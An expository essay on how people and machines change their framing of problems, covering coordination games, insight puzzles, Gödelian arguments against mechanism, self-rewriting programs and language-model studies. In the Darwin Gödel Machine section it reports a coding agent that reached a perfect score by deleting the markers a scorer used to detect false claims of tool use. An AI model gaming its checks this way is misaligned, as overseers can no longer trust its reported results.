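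Suppose two people each pick one of the same ten wooden blocks, and both win a prize if they pick the same one. They see the blocks in different arrangements, so they can't coordinate by choosing "the one on the left". If neither notices any difference between the blocks, they match one time in ten. Now suppose two blocks are red, eight are yellow, and both players notice the colours. If each picks a red block at random, they match half the time.

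One of the yellow blocks also has an odd grain, which each player notices with probability v. If everyone who notices the grain picks that block and everyone else picks a red one, a player who has noticed it wins with probability v. The odd block is then a better bet than a red one if v is 0.8, but a worse bet if v is 0.3, even though the odd block is unique and the red ones are not. Players therefore have to weigh how small a group of objects is against how likely their partner is to think of it. Bacharach and Bernasconi's experiment confirmed this trade-off and most of the theory's other claims about such games.

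A frame alone doesn't determine what players choose, though. With v at 0.8, players who notice the grain have two equilibria: they can all pick the odd block or all pick red. If they all pick red, each wins only half the time, but anyone who switched alone to the odd block would never win. To get the right answer, the theory has to assume that players choose the equilibrium that is better for both of them. Reasoning from best responses doesn't imply this, even though it seems obvious.

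A player cannot decide to notice something. In *The Doors of Perception*, Charness and Sontuoso (2022) extend this kind of theory to players who start out unaware of some attributes and can later think about new frames. They tested the model by varying which attributes their subjects were aware of. Research on puzzles gives better evidence of how a person comes to see a familiar object differently without an experimenter's help.

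### Matchsticks

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed that past experience determines how we first represent a problem, and therefore which solutions we consider. If none of these works, we reach an impasse and don't know what to do next. Changing the representation can reveal a solution, often suddenly.

In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) describe two ways people change the framework. The solver can drop an assumption about what counts as a solution (constraint relaxation) or break up a pattern normally seen as a unit (chunk decomposition). They suggest both are responses to repeated failure, and don't claim that people can do either at will.

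Their puzzles were false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks, which the solver had to correct by moving one stick. In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg had five minutes for each problem and later met a second set of the same types. These are examples of the four types, with median times:

| False equation | Solution | Assumption or pattern to give up | First set | Second set |
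|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers keep their values | 40 s | 33 s |
| I = II + II | I = III − II | Numbers and the plus sign stay as they are | 155 s | 38 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | X is a single unit | 140 s | 42 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | An equation states a calculation | Not solved in 300 s | 10 s |

Each of the four solutions takes one move, so the difficulty lay in thinking of that move. As predicted, people found it harder to drop assumptions about the whole equation than assumptions about a single number, and harder to take apart X than VII, whose parts are themselves numerals.

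A later experiment separated the two obstacles. Of 18 students who started with equations in the usual form, 61 per cent solved the problem that required a second equals sign. Another 16 started with the reverse, VI = III = III, which required turning an equals sign into a plus sign, and all of them solved it. When the problem required breaking up an X, the gap was much smaller, with 61 per cent solving it in the usual form and 69 per cent solving it with two equals signs.

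Among 78 students in Chicago, the solution rate rose from 66 per cent on the first set of problems to 96 per cent on the second, and it made little difference how closely the new problems resembled the old ones. But the researchers revealed the solution whenever a student ran out of time, so some of the improvement came from students who had not changed their representation of the problem by themselves. The result is good evidence that a new way of seeing a problem persists, but weaker evidence that people can be relied on to find one.

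Psychologists also disagree about how much solving a problem depends on representing it in a new way. In an experiment with similar problems, *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving* found that prior knowledge affects how hard a problem is, but that solving it depends mainly on searching for the move that seems to make the most progress. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich varied both factors in problems that take two moves, and found that the change of representation strongly affected solution rates, while the usefulness of such search strategies hardly mattered. In their model, people can find the answer by searching only once they represent the problem properly. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a person still has to search for the right move after the representation changes.

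### Practice that gets in the way

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how easily people can learn a framework that then keeps them from finding a simple answer. His subjects had to measure out water using three jars. In one problem, jars A, B and C held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice. Several more problems in a row had the same solution, B − A − 2C.

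The next problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The practised method still works, but subtracting 3 from 23 is much shorter. Roughly four fifths of the people who had practised used the long method, compared with almost none of those who had started with the later problems. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25, the long method gives 42 and only the short one works. Around two thirds of the practised group failed to solve this problem in the time allowed, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

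Nothing prevented the practised group from subtracting 3 from 28. They had no conflicting interests, no opponent to predict and no missing information. In the problem with two solutions, they also had no sign of trouble, because their method produced the right amount of water. A solver who reaches an impasse at least knows that something is wrong, but someone whose method works less well than it could has no such signal and may go on using it indefinitely.

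Expertise only partly protects people from fixating on a familiar solution. In 2008, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with a well-known winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Many players found the familiar win and then sincerely reported looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had.

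These experiments were designed to make people fail. Luchins chose the practice problems to mislead. Most familiar methods are familiar because they work, so someone who reconsidered every assumption before measuring out water would usually be slower. People therefore have to judge when reconsidering is worth the effort, and the chess players show that even deciding to reconsider may not be enough.

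### What should we do?

The players with the wooden blocks needed a reason to choose the better of two equilibria. A game called Hi-Lo shows the same difficulty in its simplest form. Two players each choose Hi or Lo. Each gets 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ.

Nearly everyone chooses Hi and thinks it silly to ask why. But for a player who asks "What should I do?", Hi is the better choice in this game only if the other player will choose it with a probability above one third. The other player's best choice depends in the same way on what the first is likely to do. If each expects the other to choose Lo, Lo is the best response for both, so this reasoning never rules out Lo, however far the players follow it.

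Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden each developed an alternative called team reasoning. A player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices best for the group, and does their part. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose Hi. The players don't evaluate Hi and Lo separately against a forecast of each other's choice, so the regress doesn't start.

Team reasoning also changes the answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gave the two players 2 each, the highest total in the table, so a team would choose it even though each individual would gain by defecting. In the Battle of the Sexes, however, a team that cares about the total has no reason to prefer either outing, because both give a total of 3. Even with a shared goal, the players still need a focal point or a convention.

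It is also unclear when a person should reason this way. Bacharach treated group identification as part of the frame, so a player either sees the problem as "ours" or does not. A player who sees it that way can still doubt whether the other does, so some of the uncertainty about what the other will choose becomes uncertainty about how the other is thinking. This doubt seldom matters in Hi-Lo, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma a lone team reasoner gets 0.

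Success in Hi-Lo does not show that people reason as a team. A player who expects the other to choose at random also prefers Hi, because its average payoff is then 1, compared with 0.5 for Lo. Cognitive hierarchy theory explains coordination by a few steps of this kind of reasoning.

The explanations predict different choices in a game with four options, where a match on any of three pays each player 10 and a match on the fourth pays 9. If the players can't tell the three 10s apart, two people who both aim for 10 match only a third of the time and average 3.33. A team would therefore choose the 9, the only option on which they can be sure of matching. A player who expects the other to choose at random prefers a 10, because any of the 10s pays 2.5 on average and the 9 pays 2.25. A player who thinks one step further expects the other to aim for a 10, and so aims for a 10 as well.

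Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden published two experiments in 2010 that tested these theories against each other. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers concluded that how people reason depends on the context. Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and others ran experiments with larger tables and found some signs of team reasoning, but many players behaved as if they had thought no more than one step ahead. The larger tables were harder to take in, which may have discouraged people from looking for the best joint outcome.

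### Two steps and no further

A game with a single equilibrium shows more clearly how far people follow each other's reasoning. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. In some sessions, whoever came closest to half the average won 20 German marks, then about $13.

If everyone else chooses at random, the average is about 50, so the best choice is about 25. If everyone else works that out and chooses 25, the best choice is 12.5, then 6.25, and so on towards zero. Zero is the only equilibrium, and it is easy to derive.

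Nobody chose it in the first round. The average choice was 27 when the target was half the average, and about 37 when the target was two thirds of the average. In both versions, almost half of the choices were close to the result of one or two steps of this reasoning, and only 6 to 10 per cent matched three or more steps. In the version with half the average as the target, a few people chose numbers above 50, which can never be the target.

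When the target was half the average, the winning number in the first round was about 13.5, close to what two steps of reasoning would give. A player who had reasoned all the way to zero would have lost to one who had stopped after two steps. A low number of steps can therefore reflect good judgement about other people rather than an inability to think further, and it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

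Nagel had each group play four rounds and announced the results after each. The typical choice fell towards zero, but the most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Nagel found that a simpler account fitted better, in which players adjust their choice in whichever direction would have done better in the last round. They approached the equilibrium without deriving it or changing how they thought about the game.

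This casts some doubt on the idea that people escape an infinite regress by seeing that it is pointless. Many of them may stop after two steps for the same reason in every game. A fixed number of steps would be a weakness for Holmes, because Moriarty could take one more step if he knew the number.

### A game of changing the rules

Following a convention or a traffic law works better than hoping others will notice the same things. People also need rules for making and changing such rules, and these higher-level rules raise a separate puzzle.

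In 1982, the philosopher Peter Suber invented Nomic, a game in which players move by proposing changes to the rules. The players vote on each proposal, and at first the vote must be unanimous. The game starts with 16 "immutable" rules and 13 "mutable" ones. Players can't amend an immutable rule directly, but they can vote unanimously to make it mutable and then amend it. One rule explicitly allows changes to the rules that govern rule changes.

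Another rule covers paradox. If play becomes impossible, or if a move turns out to be equally legal and illegal, the first player who can't complete a turn wins. The game therefore has a default action for its own breakdown, which clever players try to cause.

Suber designed Nomic to illustrate a problem about constitutions. Suppose a constitution's amendment clause requires a two-thirds vote, and a legislature uses such a vote to replace it with a clause that requires three quarters. In 1969, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that this makes no logical sense. The new clause gets its validity from the old one, yet it contradicts the old one, and no valid argument has a conclusion that contradicts its premises. Ross concluded that there must be a higher, unwritten norm, which could never be amended, that requires people to obey the clause until it is replaced through its own procedure.

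A simpler reply is that the old clause governs votes up to the change and the new one governs votes after it, so nobody has to follow both at once. This seems enough to remove the contradiction from the example, but it doesn't explain why the earlier clause should have authority over a time when it no longer applies. Suber answers in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that a legal system's authority rests on people's acceptance of it, not on a deduction from earlier rules. Legislatures have amended their amending clauses, and people have gone on obeying the results.

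Nomic also shows that players can change the rules while still following them, since each change is a legal move under the rules in force at the time. But players in a hopeless dispute can simply stop playing, although no rule in the set provides for this.

### Questioning the goal

Organisations face a less formal version of the same choice. In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two responses to an error. In single-loop learning, people change what they do to meet an existing goal. In double-loop learning, they also question the goal or the assumptions behind it. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees, and double-loop learning to asking why the setting should be 20 degrees.

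When Waymo's cars overwhelmed its staff with requests during the San Francisco power failure, hiring more staff would have been a single-loop response. Asking whether the cars needed to request confirmation so often was closer to a double-loop response. The distinction is relative, however. A controller that lowers the thermostat setting when the fuel bill gets too high changes its temperature goal to meet a spending goal, which it leaves unchanged. A person or company that revises some goals also has to rely on other goals that it isn't revising at the time.

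Argyris spent much of his career explaining why double-loop learning is rare. He found that managers who said they welcomed challenges to their assumptions usually acted to stay in control and avoid embarrassment. People around them then avoided awkward subjects and avoided mentioning that they were doing so. His evidence came mostly from working with organisations and analysing their conversations, without control groups like Luchins's. His explanation plausibly accounts for how a group can keep a bad framework that several of its members privately doubt.

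### Beliefs about new possibilities

Someone who notices a new option then has to fit it into beliefs they formed without it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can raise or lower the probabilities of options that were on the list from the start, but it cannot add new options to the list.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this situation in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. In their model, a possible state of the world specifies the outcome of each available action. A driver who can go or wait, and who thinks of only two outcomes, getting through or getting stuck, has four states to consider. Suppose she gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

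She then realises that she might also scrape a parked car. With three possible outcomes for each of two actions, there are nine states, five of which are new. The rule requires the old states to keep the same probabilities relative to each other. If she gives the new states a total of 0.1, the old ones become 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. If she later rules out a scrape, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original numbers, which is why the rule has its name.

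Discovering a new action changes the framework differently. If she realises that she could back up, and again considers only two outcomes, each of the four old states splits into one in which backing up gets her through and one in which it leaves her stuck. The rule requires the two parts of the first state to add up to 0.4, and likewise for the others. It doesn't determine how to divide them, and how good an idea backing up is depends on that division. The rule therefore preserves her old beliefs but gives no guidance on whether to back up. She likewise had to choose the 0.1 herself in the case of the scrape.

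The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson dispute even the part that the rule does settle. They object that becoming aware of a new possibility can be a reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose the driver thinks the car opposite is equally likely to go or to wait, and then it occurs to her that it might be driverless. If she believes that driverless cars are cautious, she should now think it more likely to wait, whereas Reverse Bayesianism would keep the odds even.

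In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2017) describe an agent who suspects that it has overlooked something and assigns some probability to an outcome it can't yet describe. This would let a driver allow for surprises before they happen. But a student who has spent four minutes on III = III + III is already certain of having overlooked something and may still not see that the plus sign can be changed into an equals sign.

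## Whether changing the framework is beyond a machine

A student who turns the plus sign in III + III into an equals sign has dropped an assumption that ruled out the answer. Some philosophers have argued that machines can't do this in general, because a machine only applies the rules it has. They reason that a rule-bound agent cannot settle some questions from inside its rules, and that people settle them by stepping outside the rules. If so, people either are not rule-bound or have an ability that machines lack.

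Gödel's first theorem supports the first premise. The dispute is mostly about the second.

### Lucas's argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine works from a finite set of assumptions by a finite set of rules, so the statements of arithmetic it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
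2. If that system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G that it cannot prove.
3. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that G is true.
4. So whichever machine someone proposes as a model of the mind, a person can do something that the machine can't.

Lucas's argument also covers rule-bound agents that choose at random among permitted steps. He does not claim that minds are better than machines overall, because his argument needs only one difference between them. In a 1990 talk, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas 2003), he took Gödel's theorem to show that reasoning is "not completely rule-bound".

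A mechanist, someone who holds that the mind is a machine, can add G to the machine's axioms. But the enlarged machine has its own Gödel sentence, which a person can again see to be true. The mechanist can then add an operation that produces an endless series of Gödel sentences. A finite rule still specifies the series, so the new machine has another Gödel sentence that is not in it. Alan Turing had objected that a person who beats one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas thought this irrelevant because the mechanist needs a single machine that matches the mind and, in his view, every candidate fails.

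Nothing that anyone has done could establish the difference between people and machines. David Boyer pointed out that a person's lifetime output is finite, so a program could reproduce it. Lucas replied that the issue is what a living person could still do. That is fair, but it makes the third premise a claim about an unlimited ability, which no number of examples can prove.

### Knowing that the machine is consistent

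Gödel's argument shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system itself can prove that conditional statement. To do better than the machine, a person also has to know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Lucas was not entitled to assume that a person could know this.

Lucas answered that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine proves every statement and would be a poor model of a mind. Lucas would ask the mechanist whether the machine can prove G. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it can't, there is a statement it doesn't prove, so it is consistent and G is true.

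But a second machine, given the same information about the first, could also conclude that G is true. In Ewerhart's centipede game, a mechanical procedure outside the players' system worked out what the players could not prove. The advantage in these cases comes from standing outside a particular system, and a machine can stand outside systems other than its own. To show that people are different, Lucas must show that they can stand outside whatever system describes their own reasoning.

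Lucas thought it reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency, because people correct their contradictions when they notice them, don't go on to assert just anything, and have to assume that they are consistent in order to think at all. These are good reasons to call people sensible, but weaker reasons to believe that no contradiction lies hidden in what they accept. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. Krajewski (2020) counts our inability to prove our own consistency among the corollaries that do follow from Gödel's theorems.

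Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a paper first published in 1967, works out what follows if we grant that Lucas can prove only truths. It considers a machine W and three claims:

- Lucas can prove that W includes basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that he can prove everything W proves.
- W proves everything Lucas can prove, along with whatever follows from it by ordinary logic.

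Since Lucas can prove only truths, the statements he can prove are consistent, and this argument proves that they are. By the second claim, he can therefore prove that W is consistent. The first claim lets him express W's consistency in the arithmetical form that Gödel's second theorem uses. By the third claim, W also proves this arithmetical statement. But a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so W proves falsehoods, and by the second claim so does Lucas. This contradicts the starting point that he can prove only truths.

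At least one of the three claims is therefore false. Lucas rejects the third, but Benacerraf points out that we could reject one of the others. Lucas may be a machine whose program is so complicated that he can't find out which machine he is. Even if he read the program, he could not establish both that it includes arithmetic and that he can prove everything it proves.

In *Satan stultified*, his reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) accepts that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics. Gödel concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The philosopher Peter Koellner quotes Gödel's remark that the second alternative seems to refute the view that people create mathematics, since a creator would know everything about what he created.

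### Whiteley's sentence

In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas that the argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". People remember the reply for the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which is quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

If Lucas asserts the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" and it is true, he is inconsistent. If he can't assert it without becoming inconsistent, it is true, and everyone else can assert it. By the standard Lucas applies to machines, his critics would then have an ability he lacks. But each critic has the same trouble with a version of the sentence that names that critic.

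The parallel is not exact, since Gödel's sentence is a definite statement of arithmetic. Lucas thought we could dismiss sentences such as "This statement is untrue" because it is unclear what they state, and he could say the same of Whiteley's sentence. Still, Whiteley's sentence shows how someone can fail to assert a truth that everybody else can easily assert, without being any less able than they are.

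### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose gave a new argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two separate arguments in the book and thinks the second, which most readers had ignored, is the more interesting. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. On the supposition, F is therefore sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that she is F.
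3. She can therefore conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But F′ captures everything she can conclude on the supposition that she is F, so it can prove the sentence after all. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning.

The mathematician only supposes that she is F and never has to find out which machine she is, which partly answers Benacerraf. The argument depends instead on her knowing that she is sound. Chalmers considers this its weakest point and argues that claiming to know this leads to a contradiction. If he is right, the contradiction in step 5 gives no reason to reject the supposition that she is F.

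Mathematicians also make mistakes. Drew McDermott cites Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which contained an error that nobody pointed out in print until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as unassailably true. McDermott found this category too vague to support the argument. In *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman also pointed out technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorem.

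Penrose then proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in the brain. Most of the critics thought that this proposal had little support without the argument from Gödel.

### Rules for changing rules

A more modest claim is that, in practice, a program may always be stuck with some higher-level rules, because any rules it has for changing its rules are rules too.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adds unproved statements to its axioms and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that the machine must choose its new axioms either at random or by rules. He argued that random choices would be a poor imitation of intelligence, and that we could apply Gödel's method to any rules.

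This reply overlooks machines that can retract statements they have accepted. Gödel's first theorem concerns systems whose theorems a program could list. Suppose a machine works through all statements of arithmetic in a fixed order and accepts each one provisionally. Whenever it finds a contradiction, it rejects the latest statement involved, accepts that statement's negation, and reconsiders everything after that point. If the axioms it started with are consistent, its verdict on each statement changes only finitely often. The final verdicts are consistent and leave no statement undecided, although no program can list them.

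As a result, the machine makes errors. A theorem of Alfred Tarski implies that some of its final verdicts must be false, and it has no general way to tell which verdicts are final. Lucas noticed part of the problem when he observed that such a machine might settle on the negation of its own Gödel sentence. He thought this disqualified it as a model of a mind. But people who adopt axioms they can't prove also risk adopting false ones.

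The philosopher Judson Webb put a dilemma to Lucas. If Lucas has a reliable method for defeating any machine, a program can carry it out. If he has no such method, it's unclear why anyone should believe he can always defeat one. Lucas answered that a program could carry out each refutation, but that a person can also grasp the pattern of the whole series and see that it will continue. He admitted that he could not prove this to a determined mechanist. The feeling of having grasped a pattern is evidence, but people also have that feeling about methods that later fail.

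The regress matters little in most situations where people change their framework. A program's highest rule stays fixed, but this causes trouble only where the rule works badly. Two cars that can switch from waiting to a priority rule get past each other, even though neither can revise its rule for when to switch. It is also unclear whether people have a highest rule. If they do, Benacerraf's argument suggests that they may not be able to identify it.

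### Extending a system forever

In a 1939 paper on ordinal logics, Turing studied what a reasoner gains by repeatedly extending its axioms. The sequence starts with Peano arithmetic, called T₀. T₁ adds the axiom that T₀ is consistent, T₂ adds the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. Each new system proves the Gödel sentence of the one before. T_ω combines all of these systems, and T_ω₊₁ adds the axiom that T_ω is consistent. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers.

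To state that T_ω is consistent, we need a program that lists the systems it combines. Many programs do this, and our choice affects what T_ω₊₁ can prove. Let A be a true statement that every whole number has some property, where a program can check the property for each number. Turing showed that T_ω₊₁ proves A if we choose a suitable program to list the systems in T_ω.

The trick is to describe T_ω with a program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on while it checks the numbers. If the program ever finds a number without the property, it adds T_ω₊₁ itself to the list. If A were false, T_ω would then contain T_ω₊₁, including the axiom that T_ω is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, T_ω would be inconsistent. This argument can be carried out in T_ω₊₁, which has the axiom that T_ω is consistent, so T_ω₊₁ proves A.

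The proof is valid, but nobody can learn from it that A is true. Before relying on the axioms of T_ω₊₁, a reasoner has to know that the program describing T_ω lists only the ordinary systems, which it does only if A is true.

In 1962, Feferman used a stronger axiom at each step. Roughly, it states that if the previous system proves that a property holds of each number separately, the property holds of all numbers. Weaver's machine could not make this inference. Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic then has a proof in some system in the sequence. The difficulty is again choosing the right descriptions. He and Clifford Spector also showed that someone can continue through all the ordinals that programs can describe and still miss some true statements.

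No program can recognise every genuine description of an ordinal and reject all the others. Lucas reports that Turing called the steps by which people recognise these descriptions intuitive, and thought that we should mark clearly where a proof uses intuition. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suspected that people, like programs, would run out of new ordinals. Lucas objected that this assumes that minds have the limits of machines, which is the point in dispute. Neither of them proved his position on whether minds have those limits.

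David Lewis, who with Jane Richardson had earlier answered Scriven, made a similar criticism in *Lucas Against Mechanism*. He took Lucas to be defending an inference rule with infinitely many premises, and thought he was right to defend it. Together with ordinary arithmetic, the rule yields more truths than any machine can produce. But Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas can always tell whether a given statement is one of these truths. Lucas replied that he needs only one such truth to defeat a machine. But he needs one for every machine, and he has to recognise it each time.

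### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite itself. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. One part of the program acts while another searches for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that making the change now will serve its goal better than continuing to search. The change can affect any part of the code, including the proof search.

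Requiring a Gödel machine to prove that a change is beneficial before making it protects the machine from changes that only look beneficial, provided its axioms are true. The requirement also rules out any improvement whose benefit can't be proved from the axioms or whose proof is too long to find. If the machine rewrites the part that searches for proofs, it faces the problem that Löb's theorem creates for trusting a successor. The Gödel machine has remained mainly a theoretical design.

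In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced proofs with experiments in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent built around a language model. In each round, it takes an earlier version of itself from an archive, has the model propose a change to that version's code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive even if they score worse than their parents, because a weaker version may lead to a better one later. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 20 per cent at the start.

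Experiments can reveal improvements that nobody could prove in advance, but the wrong change can also score well. In a separate test, the agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used its tools. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims, which changed the framework but not in the way the researchers wanted.

The language model stayed the same, as did the procedure for choosing, testing and archiving versions. The agent improved its tools and working methods by following rules it could not change.

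### Infinite loops and consciousness

In an essay for Big Think, reprinted by Freethink as *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth gives a different reason for thinking that machines lack something. At Madrid airport, he watched an automated jet bridge repeatedly approach his plane and withdraw until a worker solved the problem. An engineer could add a monitor to catch such failures, but the monitor could fail, and so could a monitor of the monitor. Seth connects this to the halting problem and suggests that even the smartest AI may always be vulnerable to infinite loops.

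Seth's explanation concerns time. An algorithm is a sequence of states, and it remains the same algorithm whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps. Living creatures have to keep themselves alive in real time, which gives them a constant way of telling what is relevant. Conscious experience, he suggests, brings together the information they need for this. He concludes that, if this hypothesis is right, AI based on ordinary computation will always lack some kinds of intelligent behaviour.

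The jet bridge's failure has a simpler explanation. It lacked an instruction such as "after five failed attempts, stop and call someone", which would have ended its loop without requiring it to understand what was wrong. The halting problem rules out a perfect test of whether a program will stop, but a time limit doesn't need one because it ends every run that takes too long, including some that would have finished a minute later.

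We can even detect loops exactly in a deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory and no new input. We run two copies from the same start, one twice as fast as the other. If the program loops, the two copies will eventually be in the same state at the same time.

Seth has a point about time, since clocks were one way around Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's result about computers that never agree. But an ordinary clock was enough, and the computers didn't need to be conscious. Random choices let the dining philosophers eat, and outside input freed the jet bridge. That input came from a worker who wasn't caught in the loop, so the example doesn't compare a machine with a person in the same position. Two people who keep stepping to the same side of a corridor would be a fairer comparison.

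Ending a loop is also easier than finding a better plan. A timer can stop a jet bridge's failed attempts to reach the plane, but it can't work out what the bridge should try next, so Seth's argument is stronger here. He accepts that people only "almost always" find a way through, and mentions compulsions, addiction and frontal lobe damage, but he counts these as disturbances of normal function and thinks they support his view. Luchins's subjects had no such disturbance, yet practice with one method kept most of them from seeing a simpler one. The essay also reports no experiment that separates consciousness from the many other differences between brains and computers.

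Reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes repeat the same text endlessly. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, this is common at low temperature, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Larger models tend to loop less, but models trained to imitate a larger one loop often, even when the larger one rarely does. All of these models run on ordinary computers, so computation alone can't explain why some loop more than others.

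The paper attributes the loops to errors in learning. If the step that makes progress is hard to learn and an easy step leads back to an earlier point, the model gives the easy step too much probability. A higher temperature reduces looping by adding randomness, but it doesn't correct these errors, and the answers remain much longer than necessary.

### Language models and new framings

Few studies have tested whether language models can reframe a problem, and most used models that companies have since replaced. In a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes repeatedly with a partner who alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it preferred, although it could predict the alternation when asked. When the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing, it began to alternate. GPT-4 could use the better framing, but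 the researchers supplied it, just as *DPBench* supplied the seating rule.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) found that groups of models can also develop a convention that nobody gave them. In each round, two copies of a model each picked a name from a short list and scored if the names matched. Each copy saw only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups came to use the same name. The groups solved a coordination problem of the kind Schelling studied, but through repetition rather than by choosing what stands out the first time.

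Models can fixate on familiar methods, as people do. In 2025, Jonathan Kim and colleagues wrote medical questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer, much as Luchins's practice problems did. The models they tested did worse on these questions than physicians did. Newer models may do better, but a good score on a published puzzle is weak evidence of insight, because the solution may have been in the training data. The matchstick equations have been in print since 1999, so a fair test needs puzzles that depend on an assumption no published puzzle has used.

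A language model is a rule-bound agent, since its trained weights and the procedure for picking words determine the probability of everything it writes. But those rules are arithmetic operations on a very large set of numbers, and none of them is a rule that a plus sign must stay a plus sign. So we can't infer which assumptions a model can drop from the fact that it follows rules.

Lucas's first premise also fits such a model badly. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, so if we treated everything they write as a theorem, we would have an inconsistent system, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas expected an inconsistent machine to assert any statement at all. A language model does not derive every possible statement from its contradictions, and it can often correct a contradiction when somebody points it out.

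Lucas accepted that a sufficiently complicated device might one day start "doing things on its own account" and answer Gödel's question correctly, but he would have called it a mind and no longer a machine. He used "machine" to mean something whose operation we can understand from the operations of its parts, with at most some random choices among fixed options. A language model on a digital computer meets that definition, even if its answers are hard to predict. If a model solved a puzzle by dropping an assumption that nobody had told it to question, it would have changed its framework and still be a machine in Lucas's sense.
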